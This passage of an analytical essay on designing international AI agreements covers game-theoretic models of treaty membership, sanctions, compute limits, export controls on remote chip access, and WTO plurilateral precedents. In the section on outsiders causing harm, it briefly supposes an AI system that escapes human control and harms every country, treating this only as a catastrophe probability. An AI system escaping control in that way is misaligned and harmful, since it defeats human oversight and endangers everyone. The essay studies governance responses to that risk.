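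Delay could also weaken the core, because control over AI may spread. Stanford HAI finds that more governments are trying to build their own AI capacity, even though advanced models and large-scale compute remain concentrated. Smaller models are also improving. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If that trend extends to dangerous capabilities, a treaty that two governments could largely enforce today would need many more members later. The founders would then have to offer those states better terms than the draft does, while controlling less of what those states wanted.

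## Whether an agreement works while some states stay out

Supporters of a single package, of an open agreement and of a leading core disagree about how much a group of states can achieve before everyone has joined. That depends on what outsiders gain from the group's efforts and how much harm they can still do. Economists have studied this problem mostly for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member would do better by leaving. The group stops growing when no outsider would do better by joining.

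### Why a voluntary group stops growing

Suppose ten equal states are considering a duty such as a limit on training runs. Each state that complies loses 4.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that complied alone would have a net loss of 3.5, so none does.

| States that comply | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
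| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 55 |

The agreement is stable with five members. If one left, the other four would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would drop the limit, and the state that left would gain nothing. A sixth state would gain 1.5 by joining but gains 5 by staying out. Together, the ten states gain half of what they would if all of them joined, and each outsider gains ten times as much as each member.

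The stable group can be smaller still. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a version of Barrett's model in which ten equal states choose how far to cut pollution instead of accepting a fixed duty. As the group grows, each member makes deeper cuts at a rising cost, so staying out becomes more attractive. The stable group has only three members, which secure about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable group can range from no states to all of them. But when there are many states, broad membership is stable only if cooperation would add little.

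Free-riding can persist even when every state joins. Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty may attract every state because its duties are too light for anyone to want to leave. All the members then do too little. The number of states in a broad AI body is therefore a poor measure of how much it changes their behaviour.

### Penalties and retaliation

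Members can change the calculation by imposing a penalty, *p*, on every outsider. With five active members, a sixth state compares

6 − 4.5 = 1.5 if it joins, with 5 − *p* if it stays out.

A state does better by joining once the penalty *p* exceeds 3.5, which is its cost of complying minus its own benefit from complying. The same penalty would bring in the seventh state and all the rest. No state incurs the penalty once all have joined, which matches Barrett's observation that a trade sanction that works never has to be used.

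The size of the penalty usually depends on how many states impose it. Suppose an outsider loses 1 in trade with each member. Four members would be enough to make a fifth state join, because it would lose 4 by staying out. But outsiders can retaliate. If each outsider also imposes a loss of 1 on each member, the five members each gain 0.5 from the limit but lose 5 in the trade war. They would do better to drop the penalty. With retaliation, a state does better by joining only when at least seven of the other nine states are already members.

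In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) modeled an agreement among equal states. In their model, each state prefers to join only once membership passes a tipping point, which is always more than half of the other countries. Universal membership and no membership are therefore both stable, and governments may get stuck with no one joining.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015. Its members would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. He modelled tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, only groups that made minimal emissions cuts were stable, but small tariffs could sustain large groups that made substantial cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg report that all, some or none of the countries joined, depending on the combination of tariff and carbon price.

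The ten-state example shows why a higher carbon price needs a larger penalty. If the duty cost 9 instead of 4.5, the necessary penalty would rise from 3.5 to 8. A strict compute limit would likewise need a stronger penalty than a mild one.

Nordhaus assumed that all countries had agreed in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg thought such a promise was not credible, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to retaliate. They also pointed out that his computer algorithm selected the outcome, so his results do not show whether governments would reach a full club.

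### Waiting until enough states have joined

An entry-into-force threshold can solve the problem of getting started. If the threshold in the example is seven states, a government risks nothing by signing early. Once seven have accepted, the rest want to join too, and every state gains 5.5. In lecture slides, Barrett called the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination", and a threshold turns some of the enforcement problem into a coordination problem.

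Barrett and Dannenberg tested this design on 400 students at two German universities, in groups of five. In every round, each student chose whether to contribute to a common good. A group could also vote for a link that made contributors and non-contributors impose losses on each other, as in a trade war. In half of the groups, one vote was enough to create the link. The other groups needed enough votes to pass the tipping point, and students who voted for the link then had to contribute for five rounds.

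When little trade was at stake, all 20 groups with the single-vote rule tried the link, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. With the threshold, 15 of 20 groups tried it and succeeded. When more trade was at stake, 19 of 20 groups tried the link under each rule. Fifteen of them succeeded with a single vote, and almost all succeeded with the threshold. The threshold made failure less likely once a group tried the link, but some groups never tried it.

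The students were equals, knew exactly what each choice would earn them, and had 25 rounds to practise. Governments negotiating an AI agreement know much less about what their choices will bring, and they cannot practise first.

### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances could enter into force only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. It took effect on 1 January 1989 and bans trade in those substances between parties and non-parties. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research which found that, because of this ban, early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.

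Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so threats to use them are hard to believe. Barrett thought the threat was credible in this case mainly because of leakage, meaning that factories outside the treaty could expand to replace the production that members cut. This gave members their own reason to stop trading with outsiders. When Russia threatened not to comply with the protocol, the other parties implicitly threatened its trade, and their threat worked.

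Ozone was also an easier problem than most. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that people could understand (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement and reasonable substitutes for the chemicals. Some influential states expected to benefit even from acting alone. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) attributes the protocol's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. A fund and a grace period made joining easier for developing countries. The trade ban therefore explains only part of the protocol's success.

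A compute limit differs from the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals because developers have no comparable substitute for compute, and governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The form of the protocol's threshold for entry into force is easier to apply to compute, because it counted shares of consumption as well as states. But its two-thirds share would not suit a compute limit. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance in 2025 and China had 15 per cent, so the treaty could enter into force without China. To make both countries necessary, drafters would have to set the share above 85 per cent or name them in the text.

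Members would also need something to withhold from outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg note that tariffs are already low in most countries, so lowering them further gives outsiders less reason to join than raising them would. Access to chips might be a stronger incentive, but denying it to outsiders could create a legal problem. Barrett thought the ozone ban clearly conflicted with the trade rule against discrimination, although no country had complained to the WTO when he wrote in 1999.

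### When one outsider can cause the whole harm

In the ten-state example, each state that complies adds the same benefit, but some AI dangers may work differently. If one developer could train a system that escaped human control and harmed every country, limits elsewhere would not prevent that harm.

Suppose only three of the ten states can carry out such a training run. The table shows the chance of a disaster if each unrestrained state has the same independent chance of causing one and states that join have none.

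| Chance that each unrestrained state causes a disaster | No capable state joins | One joins | Two join | All three join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 66 per cent | 51 per cent | 30 per cent | 0 |
| 90 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 0 |

If each of the three capable states has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, an agreement between two of them more than halves the risk. If the chance is 90 per cent, the same agreement barely helps. People who think any capable developer would probably cause a catastrophe should therefore care most about including the last capable state, while people who expect accidents to be rarer can reasonably support a partial agreement. The seven other states do not change either result, so a treaty with nine members that leaves out a capable state could leave more danger than a treaty with only the three capable states.

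The incentive to leave also changes when every capable state must comply to prevent a disaster. If prevention is worth 10 to each of three capable states and the burden of complying is 4.5, each gains 5.5 while all of them comply. A state that left would bring the danger back for itself as well as for others, so it has no reason to leave unless it expects to gain more than 5.5 by continuing alone, doubts that the danger is real, or suspects that another member is cheating. Inspections and a shared view of the risk may do more than a penalty to hold such a group together.

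### Test standards, incident reports and compute limits

Shared test standards can work with partial membership because members can keep much of the benefit to themselves. If states outside the group of five get nothing from its mutual recognition of test results, a sixth state would gain 1.5 by joining and nothing by staying out. The group would therefore grow to ten without any penalty for staying out. It would still need five states to begin, because each member of a group of four would lose 0.5.

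According to Barrett and Dannenberg, an international agreement spread a new technical standard for oil tankers because the standard became more useful as others adopted it, and because coastal states had a reason to keep non-complying ships out of their ports. An AI testing method could spread in the same way if the first states to adopt it had large markets, but it would do little to restrain a developer that did not sell in those markets.

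**Incident reporting** combines private and shared benefits. Members that exchange reports learn about each other's failures and can withhold the details from outsiders. But if a developer fixes a fault in a model that it sells worldwide, outsiders benefit too. The burden of reporting may also be light enough to avoid free-riding. If reporting placed a burden of 0.8 on a state and gave every state a benefit of 1, each government would gain by reporting even if no one else did. The main burdens are likely to be embarrassment and the exposure of secrets, which some governments would rate much higher than 0.8.

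A reporting agreement can produce useful reports even if some states stay out, but its value depends on where incidents happen. An agreement among fifty states with few AI developers might reveal less than a reporting channel between the United States and China.

Whether compute limits can work while some states stay out depends on what the limits are meant to do. If the aim is to reduce the number of risky training runs, each member contributes something, and the main problem is free-riding. If the aim is to prevent every run above a dangerous level, the agreement needs every state where such a run is possible, including states without frontier developers if foreign companies can rent enough computing power there.

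### Computing power that moves abroad

US export controls show how computing can move to countries outside a set of restrictions. After Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

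In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, the licence requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

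A separate part of the rule applies worldwide. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that officials combine the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between sites. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre later begins serving these customers.

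The American threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the H100 speed assumed earlier, that many chips could reach the level of training compute banned by Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 15 days. The American threshold is also about 47 times that treaty's 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters. A rule meant to slow a rival can leave out many data centres that a treaty against superintelligence would have to cover.

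The rule shows that US officials are worried about relocated compute and are willing to restrict countries that are not their main concern. It does not show how much computing would move under a treaty. Chinese companies went abroad because suppliers could not sell them the best chips, whereas a developer under a compute limit would go abroad to avoid its own government's rules. But in both cases, a host country could profit from renting out computing power that others had restricted.

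The bureau also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its export control system. These penalties fall on outsiders, but one government chose them, and no group agreed on a threshold beforehand. China promised countermeasures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In 2025 China had answered an expansion of US export restrictions with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures under a truce. Such retaliation is a serious objection to applying Nordhaus's results to chips.

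### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Better algorithms can weaken a compute limit even if no chips move, but how quickly they do so is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate is close to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assumed.

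That range becomes very wide over the life of a treaty. Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ operations today, and progress continues at a constant rate for four years.

| Time for the required computation to halve | Reduction after four years | Operations then needed | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | About 11-fold | 9 × 10²² | About two months |
| 8 months | 64-fold | 1.6 × 10²² | About 11 days |
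| 5 months | About 780-fold | 1.3 × 10²¹ | Less than a day |

Today the same chips would need about two years. A group that included every capable state when the treaty began could therefore be missing several capable states four years later. In the example with three capable states, one of the other seven might become able to cause the disaster without buying any chips.

The estimates measure how well models predict text, which may not track dangerous abilities closely. A model could also gain abilities from later training or from more computing power when it answers questions. Each cut in the threshold would require more governments to cooperate, so drafters who want a small founding group need either a way to bring in other states before they become capable or another measure of danger, such as test results.

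### Unequal states and uncertain harm

States differ in size, which can help a treaty begin. Suppose that when one large state complies, every country, including that state, gains 5, and the state gives up 4.5. It comes out 0.5 ahead even if it acts alone. FAO notes that differences between countries make it easier to see who would start an agreement, but they can also make more than one group of members stable. Barrett's theory can then explain why cooperation stops, but not predict which states will join. A large state has less reason to act alone on AI if a rival would catch up while it paused.

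States also differ in what they want. Barrett considered sanctions acceptable only against free-riders, not against countries with no interest in the benefit a treaty provides. A government that thinks superintelligence is impossible would see a chip ban as coercion, even if the members saw it as a response to free-riding. Compensation could make joining worthwhile for such a government without changing its view of the risk.

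The threshold for disaster may be too uncertain to motivate anyone. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe, but did not know exactly how much was enough. Together with earlier experiments, the results suggest that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold before people act together to avoid catastrophe. Even when the range was narrow, groups did not contribute enough to be certain of safety.

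Proposed compute thresholds vary ten-thousandfold, partly because they have different aims, such as reporting or a ban. But nobody has identified a level of compute at which training becomes catastrophic. Governments can still agree on a number, as they do for speed limits. They will find it harder to hold one another to it if a state can exceed the limit once, see no disaster, and conclude that the limit was too strict.

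## Whether opt-in agreements grow

An opt-in agreement that leaves out important states at first may still work if they join later, and supporters often expect them to. Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of such agreements, quotes Australian officials who discussed recent WTO examples with a parliamentary committee. The officials said that if enough members accepted the rules, these could become "new de facto trade rules", and over time the process "would be multilateralised". No AI agreement is old enough to test that expectation, but trade agreements have membership records going back to 1979.

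### Optional codes that a package made universal

The Tokyo Round of trade talks ended in 1979 with nine optional agreements, often called codes. Each member of the GATT, the trade system that preceded the WTO, could sign whichever it liked. Rich countries signed most of them, while few of the poorest signed any. The code on technical barriers to trade was among the most popular, yet it had fewer than fifty signatories at the end of 1994, when the GATT had 128 members.

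In 1995, revised versions of five codes on technical barriers to trade, subsidies, anti-dumping duties, customs valuation and import licensing began to bind every WTO member. Their membership jumped because negotiators had put them into the WTO's single package, not because outsiders had watched them work for fifteen years and decided to join.

The codes gave negotiators rules that some governments had already tried. An AI testing code could become universal in the same way, but only if states later wanted to join a larger organisation enough to accept the code as a condition of entry. No AI body yet offers benefits comparable to those of WTO membership.

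The other four agreements stayed optional. Those on dairy products and beef ended in 1997, while those on civil aircraft and government procurement continue. The procurement agreement lets companies from member countries bid for one another's public contracts. It had about a dozen parties when it took effect in 1981, counting the European Community as one, and 22 by 2024. Those 22 parties cover 49 WTO members, including the EU's member states, so some of the growth in coverage came from states that were covered automatically when they joined the EU.

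Newcomers to the procurement agreement must negotiate which public bodies and contracts they will open to foreign bidders. China applied in 2007 and was still negotiating more than fifteen years later. An AI agreement that gave members access to one another's computing centres could face similar delays in admitting newcomers, because existing members would have to judge whether each applicant offered enough in return.

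### Free trade in information technology

The Information Technology Agreement grew faster. In December 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on products such as computers, chips and telecommunications equipment, provided that participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in them. Enough others joined within months to reach that share. By the mid-2020s the agreement had more than 80 members, which accounted for about 97 per cent of that trade.

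Membership almost tripled, even though outsiders share the benefits and so have an incentive to free-ride. One reason is that abolishing these tariffs gives a country's own businesses cheaper equipment. Another is that governments entering the WTO after 1996, including China, commonly had to promise to join. Some of the growth therefore depended on governments wanting to belong to the wider organisation, as it did with the Tokyo Round codes.

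Joining the original agreement did not commit a government to join later expansions. In 2015 a group of members extended the agreement to 201 more products, worth $1.3 trillion, but India, an original

-agreement member, stayed out. According to the Hinrich Foundation (2022), the expansion covers 53 WTO members and about 90 per cent of world trade in the added products.

The case is a reasonable guide to how an agreement on cheaper AI hardware might spread, but a poor one for compute limits, because they would not make anything cheaper for the states that accept them.

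### From about 90 negotiators to 66 adopters

The WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce is closer to AI regulation, since much of it concerns domestic law on digital business. For example, parties must have a legal framework that protects personal data, and their customs authorities must generally accept forms electronically. Many other clauses require parties only to "endeavour" to do something, such as follow international standards for electronic invoices.

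Seventy-one WTO members signed the first statement on the e-commerce talks, and 76 announced in January 2019 that they would negotiate, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*. Around 90 took part in the negotiations, which ended in 2024, according to World Trade Scanner's *E-Commerce Agreement May Move to Plurilateral Frame Soon* (2026). In February 2025 and again in December, participants asked the WTO to add the agreement to its annex of plurilateral agreements, but both requests failed for lack of consensus.

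On 28 March 2026, 66 members announced that they would apply the agreement among themselves in the meantime. The group had grown by about a quarter during the talks, then shrank by about a quarter when governments had to decide whether to accept the result. Brazil, Colombia and the United States all submitted proposals in 2018, but none was among the 66. A government can join a negotiation to influence the text or watch its rivals, so participation in talks is weak evidence of how many states will accept the duties.

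The 66 adopters account for about 70 per cent of world trade. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists them under 40 names, because the European Union appears once for its 27 member states. Only four adopters are least-developed countries: Benin, Burkina Faso, The Gambia and Laos.

Poor countries have heard both favorable and unfavorable estimates of what the rules would do for them. The WTO projects that the agreement would add $8.7 trillion to world output by 2040 if every member applied it, with the largest benefits in poorer economies. India's commerce ministry, in a joint submission, argued that a ban on duties on digital goods could cost developing countries $10 billion a year in tariff revenue. Deccan Chronicle's *A Group of WTO Members Adopt E-Com Agreement, Extension of Moratorium* reported both figures. The figures measure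 different things, and a finance minister may care more about revenue lost next year than about growth by 2040.

### How a government joins the e-commerce agreement

Under Article 29, any WTO member may join by depositing an acceptance with the director-general. Existing parties do not vote on applicants or negotiate their terms. This makes the agreement an open opt-in one, at least for WTO members, and its entry clause would be easy to copy into an AI treaty.

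Article 34 limits that openness. When a government joins, it and any existing party can each refuse to apply the agreement to the other. In an AI agreement with the same clause, the United States and China could both accept a common testing method but decline to apply it to each other. Membership would then look almost universal even though the agreement did not apply to the most important relationship.

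The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. An acceptance by the EU counts as 27, one for each member state, so 18 others are enough once the EU has accepted. By July 2026 the number of participants had risen to 67, of which 40 were outside the EU. If all 40 accepted and the EU did not, they would still be five short, so the agreement cannot take effect without the EU unless new participants come forward.

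The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention counts only once towards the threshold of five ratifications. The hypothetical AI agreement needed fifteen acceptances, which the EU could supply alone under the e-commerce rule. Drafters therefore need to decide how to count a bloc before they set the threshold.

Article 3 gives outsiders no rights or obligations. Article 11 bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, but covers only transmissions between people or companies of the parties. Parties keep their existing WTO obligations, however, so they would have to extend this duty-free treatment to other WTO members wherever most-favoured-nation treatment applied.

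The text may change after a government joins. Article 35 requires a review within two years of entry into force and allows parties to reopen subjects they could not settle in the original talks. An amendment that alters rights and duties takes effect once two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, but it binds only parties that have accepted it, so a cautious government can decline new duties.

### An interim system outside the WTO's rulebook

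An annex to the agreement mainly replaces the WTO's dispute system, which the parties cannot use while the agreement is outside the WTO rulebook. They have copied most of the WTO's procedures and put their own committee in charge. Three arbitrators decide any appeal, normally within 90 days. If the WTO later adopts the agreement, the annex will apply only to unfinished disputes for which governments have made no other arrangement.

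By default, the arbitrators come from another opt-in arrangement, which some WTO members created because the WTO's appeals body cannot hear cases. That arrangement has kept growing. wtoplurilaterals.info, a website that tracks such agreements, lists the United Kingdom, Malaysia, Paraguay, Barbados, Moldova and Liechtenstein among the governments that have joined. Each new participant gains a way to settle appeals with the others, and nobody outside the arrangement can block its entry.

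The e-commerce group still relies on the WTO for staff and on the WTO's director-general to hold the treaty documents. Some governments that usually favour plurilateral agreements have since come to support Jane Kelsey's objection to this arrangement. In July 2026 the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan did not object to the content of the rules.

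The argument continued in October, when the United States said the director-general had no authority to hold acceptances for an agreement the WTO had not adopted, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026). An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by having a willing government hold its acceptances, as many treaties do, and by paying for its own small secretariat.

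India and the United States are outside the agreement for different reasons. India objects to plurilateral agreements in general and wants to keep the option of taxing digital imports. The US government was still reviewing its position in March, according to Channel NewsAsia's *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules*. The United States supports a permanent ban on such duties, so that part of the agreement is not why it has stayed out.

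Participants hope the agreement will enter into force by mid-2027. It is unclear how many have deposited acceptances, and some still have domestic procedures to complete. Switzerland opened a public consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027, according to a government notice republished by Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*. The agreement's growth after entry into force will be better evidence than its membership so far, because outsiders will then be able to see what burdens the rules impose and what members gain.

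### Wide support that has not produced an agreement in force

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which India blocked in March 2026, has almost twice as many participants. It had 128 early that month, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement at the General Council Meeting, 10-11 March 2026* (EEAS, 2026). Bangladesh became the 129th later in March, according to the law firm Economic Laws Practice's *WTO Ministerial Conference 14* (2026), and Comoros became the 130th in May. By October there were 131, or 79 per cent of the WTO's members.

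Participants have asked the WTO to adopt the agreement twelve times since 2024 without success, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). They have chosen to keep seeking consensus, whereas the smaller e-commerce group decided to go ahead without consensus. The number of supporters is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agreement will take effect if one outsider can block it. It is also easy to support an agreement that does not yet bind anyone, so some of the 131 supporters may hesitate when they have to ratify it.

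Some participants also dislike the method, and may fear the precedent it sets even when they want a particular agreement. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group has 64 members at the WTO, and 40 of them take part in the investment agreement. Yet in October the group submitted a paper on WTO reform that dealt only with limiting the harm plurilateral agreements might do. The group argued, as India does, that such agreements must stay within the WTO's mandate and are no substitute for consensus.

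In September, India proposed its own safeguards for plurilateral agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) leaves open whether this means that India's resistance is softening.

### The end of a rule that every member had shared

A universal rule can also lose members, even all of them at once. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed this moratorium by consensus for almost three decades. At the ministerial conference in March 2026, the United States wanted a permanent ban on these duties, while India was reportedly willing to accept a two-year extension of the moratorium. Ministers did not agree, and the moratorium lapsed.

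Further talks in Geneva ended on 7 May with Brazil still opposed to a four-year extension. The United States and 18 other members then announced that they would continue the ban among themselves from the next day and invited others to join, according to Nation Thailand's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*. John Denton, the head of the International Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the pact as a stopgap but said it was no substitute for a WTO-wide agreement. The moratorium was still lapsed in October, according to *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026).

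Under the consensus rule, a single objection kept the investment agreement out of the rulebook. One objection was also enough to end the moratorium, because that ban expired by default unless everyone renewed it. The ban in the e-commerce agreement will be harder to end. Parties must review it in the fifth year, but it continues unless they amend it. If an AI agreement needs regular renewal by consensus, any member can end it by refusing to renew it. To keep compute thresholds current, drafters could set review dates but leave the old threshold in force until members agree on a new one.

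The moratorium's end also left governments with overlapping promises. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Norway and Argentina belong to both the US-led pact and the e-commerce group. Businesses in those six countries may gain some certainty, but because the two agreements have different members and terms, they must now check which promise covers each trading partner.

### A universal agreement that members accepted gradually

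By contrast, all WTO members approved the text of the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies in June 2022, before any of them ratified it. It came into force in September 2025, after two-thirds had accepted it. More members joined afterwards, including India, which became the 123rd in July 2026 (Ambey, *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies agreement, becomes 123rd member*). So India, the leading opponent of plurilateral agreements, was willing to join late when it had first had a say over the text.

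This case resembles a compute limit more closely than the trade deals do. Governments restrict support for their own fishing fleets to protect stocks that other countries also use. However, the agreement mainly covers subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks and for some fishing on the unregulated high seas. Members have not agreed on a second set of rules against subsidies that make fleets too large. Those rules would restrict national capacity more directly. Capping training runs would probably raise the same difficulty, and national security would give governments another reason to refuse.

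### What separates the agreements that grew

| Agreement | Membership over time | How newcomers join | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Tokyo Round codes | Fewer than 50 each before 1995, then every WTO member | By accepting the WTO package | Revised versions bind all members |
| Government procurement | About 12 parties in 1981, 22 by 2024 | By negotiating with existing parties | In force |
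| Information technology | 29 in 1996, more than 80 by the mid-2020s | By cutting the listed tariffs | In force |
| Electronic commerce | 71 at the first statement, about 90 in the talks, 67 in 2026 | By depositing an acceptance | Waiting for 45 acceptances |
| Investment facilitation | 128 in March 2026, 131 in October | By supporting the text | Blocked |
| Fisheries subsidies | All members approved the text in 2022; 123 had accepted by July 2026 | By depositing an acceptance | In force since September 2025 |

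Simple entry terms seem to help an agreement gain members. A government joining the Information Technology Agreement accepts much the same list of tariff cuts as everyone else, whereas an applicant to the procurement agreement has to negotiate which public contracts it will open to foreign companies. But the procurement agreement's obligations are also more demanding, because a minister who opens those contracts may face protests from local suppliers. This political difficulty could explain the agreement's slow growth just as well as the entry procedure does.

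There is less evidence that members should keep the benefits to themselves. The procurement agreement excludes outsiders and remains fairly small, while the Information Technology Agreement extends its tariff cuts to outsiders and has spread widely. The two agreements place such different burdens on members that this comparison doesn't refute the theory that exclusion discourages free-riding, but it does mean that exclusion alone is not enough to make a group grow.

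Subject matter is another possible explanation. Plurilateral talks on trade in services began in 2013 and talks on environmental goods began in 2014, and both stalled in 2016. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2024), judged that later initiatives did better after governments turned from opening markets to making trade and investment easier. The Information Technology Agreement does not fit that pattern, because it opened markets and still grew.

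Outside pressure to join is the clearest common feature of the most widely joined agreements. Governments accepted the five codes because they wanted to be in the WTO, and some joined the Information Technology Agreement for the same reason. This weakens the case that a good opt-in agreement will attract every government on its merits alone. It also suggests a role for both designs, in which a small group tests the rules under an opt-in agreement before a single package extends them to more governments.

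These comparisons cannot establish what causes growth, because there are only a few agreements and they differ in subject, cost, entry rules and leading members. Talks that fail to produce an agreement leave no membership record, so a list of surviving agreements makes growth look more likely than it is. The result also depends on the dates chosen, since membership in the e-commerce talks grew from 2017 to 2024 but fell from 2024 to 2026.

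These cases make it plausible that an AI testing standard would gain members over time if its duties are modest, joining is simple and members' markets are large enough to matter. They give little reason to expect the same of a compute limit, because few of the governments that joined late had to hold back an industry they considered vital to their security. A founding group that needs China or the United States should not assume that either will join later because the first members are satisfied.

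## Who writes the rules that later members accept

A state that joins an agreement late accepts a text that others wrote. Open accession stops the founders from refusing entry, but it gives newcomers no influence over what the founders have already settled. For example, a government joins the WTO electronic commerce agreement by depositing its acceptance, so it has no opportunity to request changes as a condition of joining.

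### What the founders settle first

Suppose the twelve founders of the invented AI agreement approve a safety test written in English. In year three, a state where most people speak Swahili joins as the thirteenth member. Its regulator has to accept certificates based on the English test, which provide little evidence of how a model behaves in Swahili. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the members, the newcomer must persuade eight of the twelve founders. By then, developers may have tested 200 models at $200,000 each, and they would resist a new method that made them repeat $40 million of work.

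Definitions and laboratory accreditation have a similar effect. The founders' definition of a "serious accident" determines which events every later member must report. If the founders accredit only laboratories in their own countries, a newcomer's developers must pay for tests abroad, and its engineers gain little of the experience they would need to propose a better method. Founders can also ask more of newcomers than they asked of themselves, unless the agreement forbids it, as Hoekman and Sabel's code of conduct would.

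States that never join can come under pressure to follow the rules too. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a European committee of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries that is drafting AI standards. Developers that follow such standards can be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. A Kenyan company that sells in Europe therefore has a good reason to follow them, though Kenya has no vote on the committee. The WTO agreement on technical barriers adds legal pressure on governments to use international standards, even those they had no part in writing.

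### Who takes part

In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which counted the countries that were party to seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD and G20 principles, the Bletchley declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe convention. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118, about three-fifths of the UN's members, were party to none.

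The sample left out instruments open to every state, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so it measured exclusion from selective groups, not from AI diplomacy as a whole. About ninety states, counting EU members, have now signed the Council of Europe convention, the WAICO treaty or the San Francisco Declaration. These are different instruments, so the figures do not form a trend, and a state can sign a text without having helped shape it.

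Membership of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, is a better guide to who can influence technical rules. Participating members vote on drafts, while observing members can comment but not vote in the committee. Diab (2024), the committee's chair, described the rule as "one country one vote" in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*. Rwanda's vote therefore counts as much as that of the United States.

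In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of the AI standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. By September 2025, the committee had 49 participating and 26 observing members, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About a hundred of ISO's 175 national members still had no part in it.

Developing countries' share of SC 42's membership has changed little as the committee has grown. Diab (2023), in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, put it at 33 per cent of 60 members, or about 20. The 2025 plan puts it at "over 33 per cent" of 75, or about 25. On those figures, roughly five of the fifteen additional members were developing countries. Neither document defines "developing countries".

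A roster of 41 participating members from about 2024 allows a closer look, using the World Bank's income groups.

| Income group | Participating members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 28 | United States, Japan, Saudi Arabia |
| Upper-middle | 6 | China, Malaysia, Türkiye |
| Lower-middle | 4 | Egypt, India, the Philippines, Zimbabwe |
| Low | 3 | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda, Uganda |

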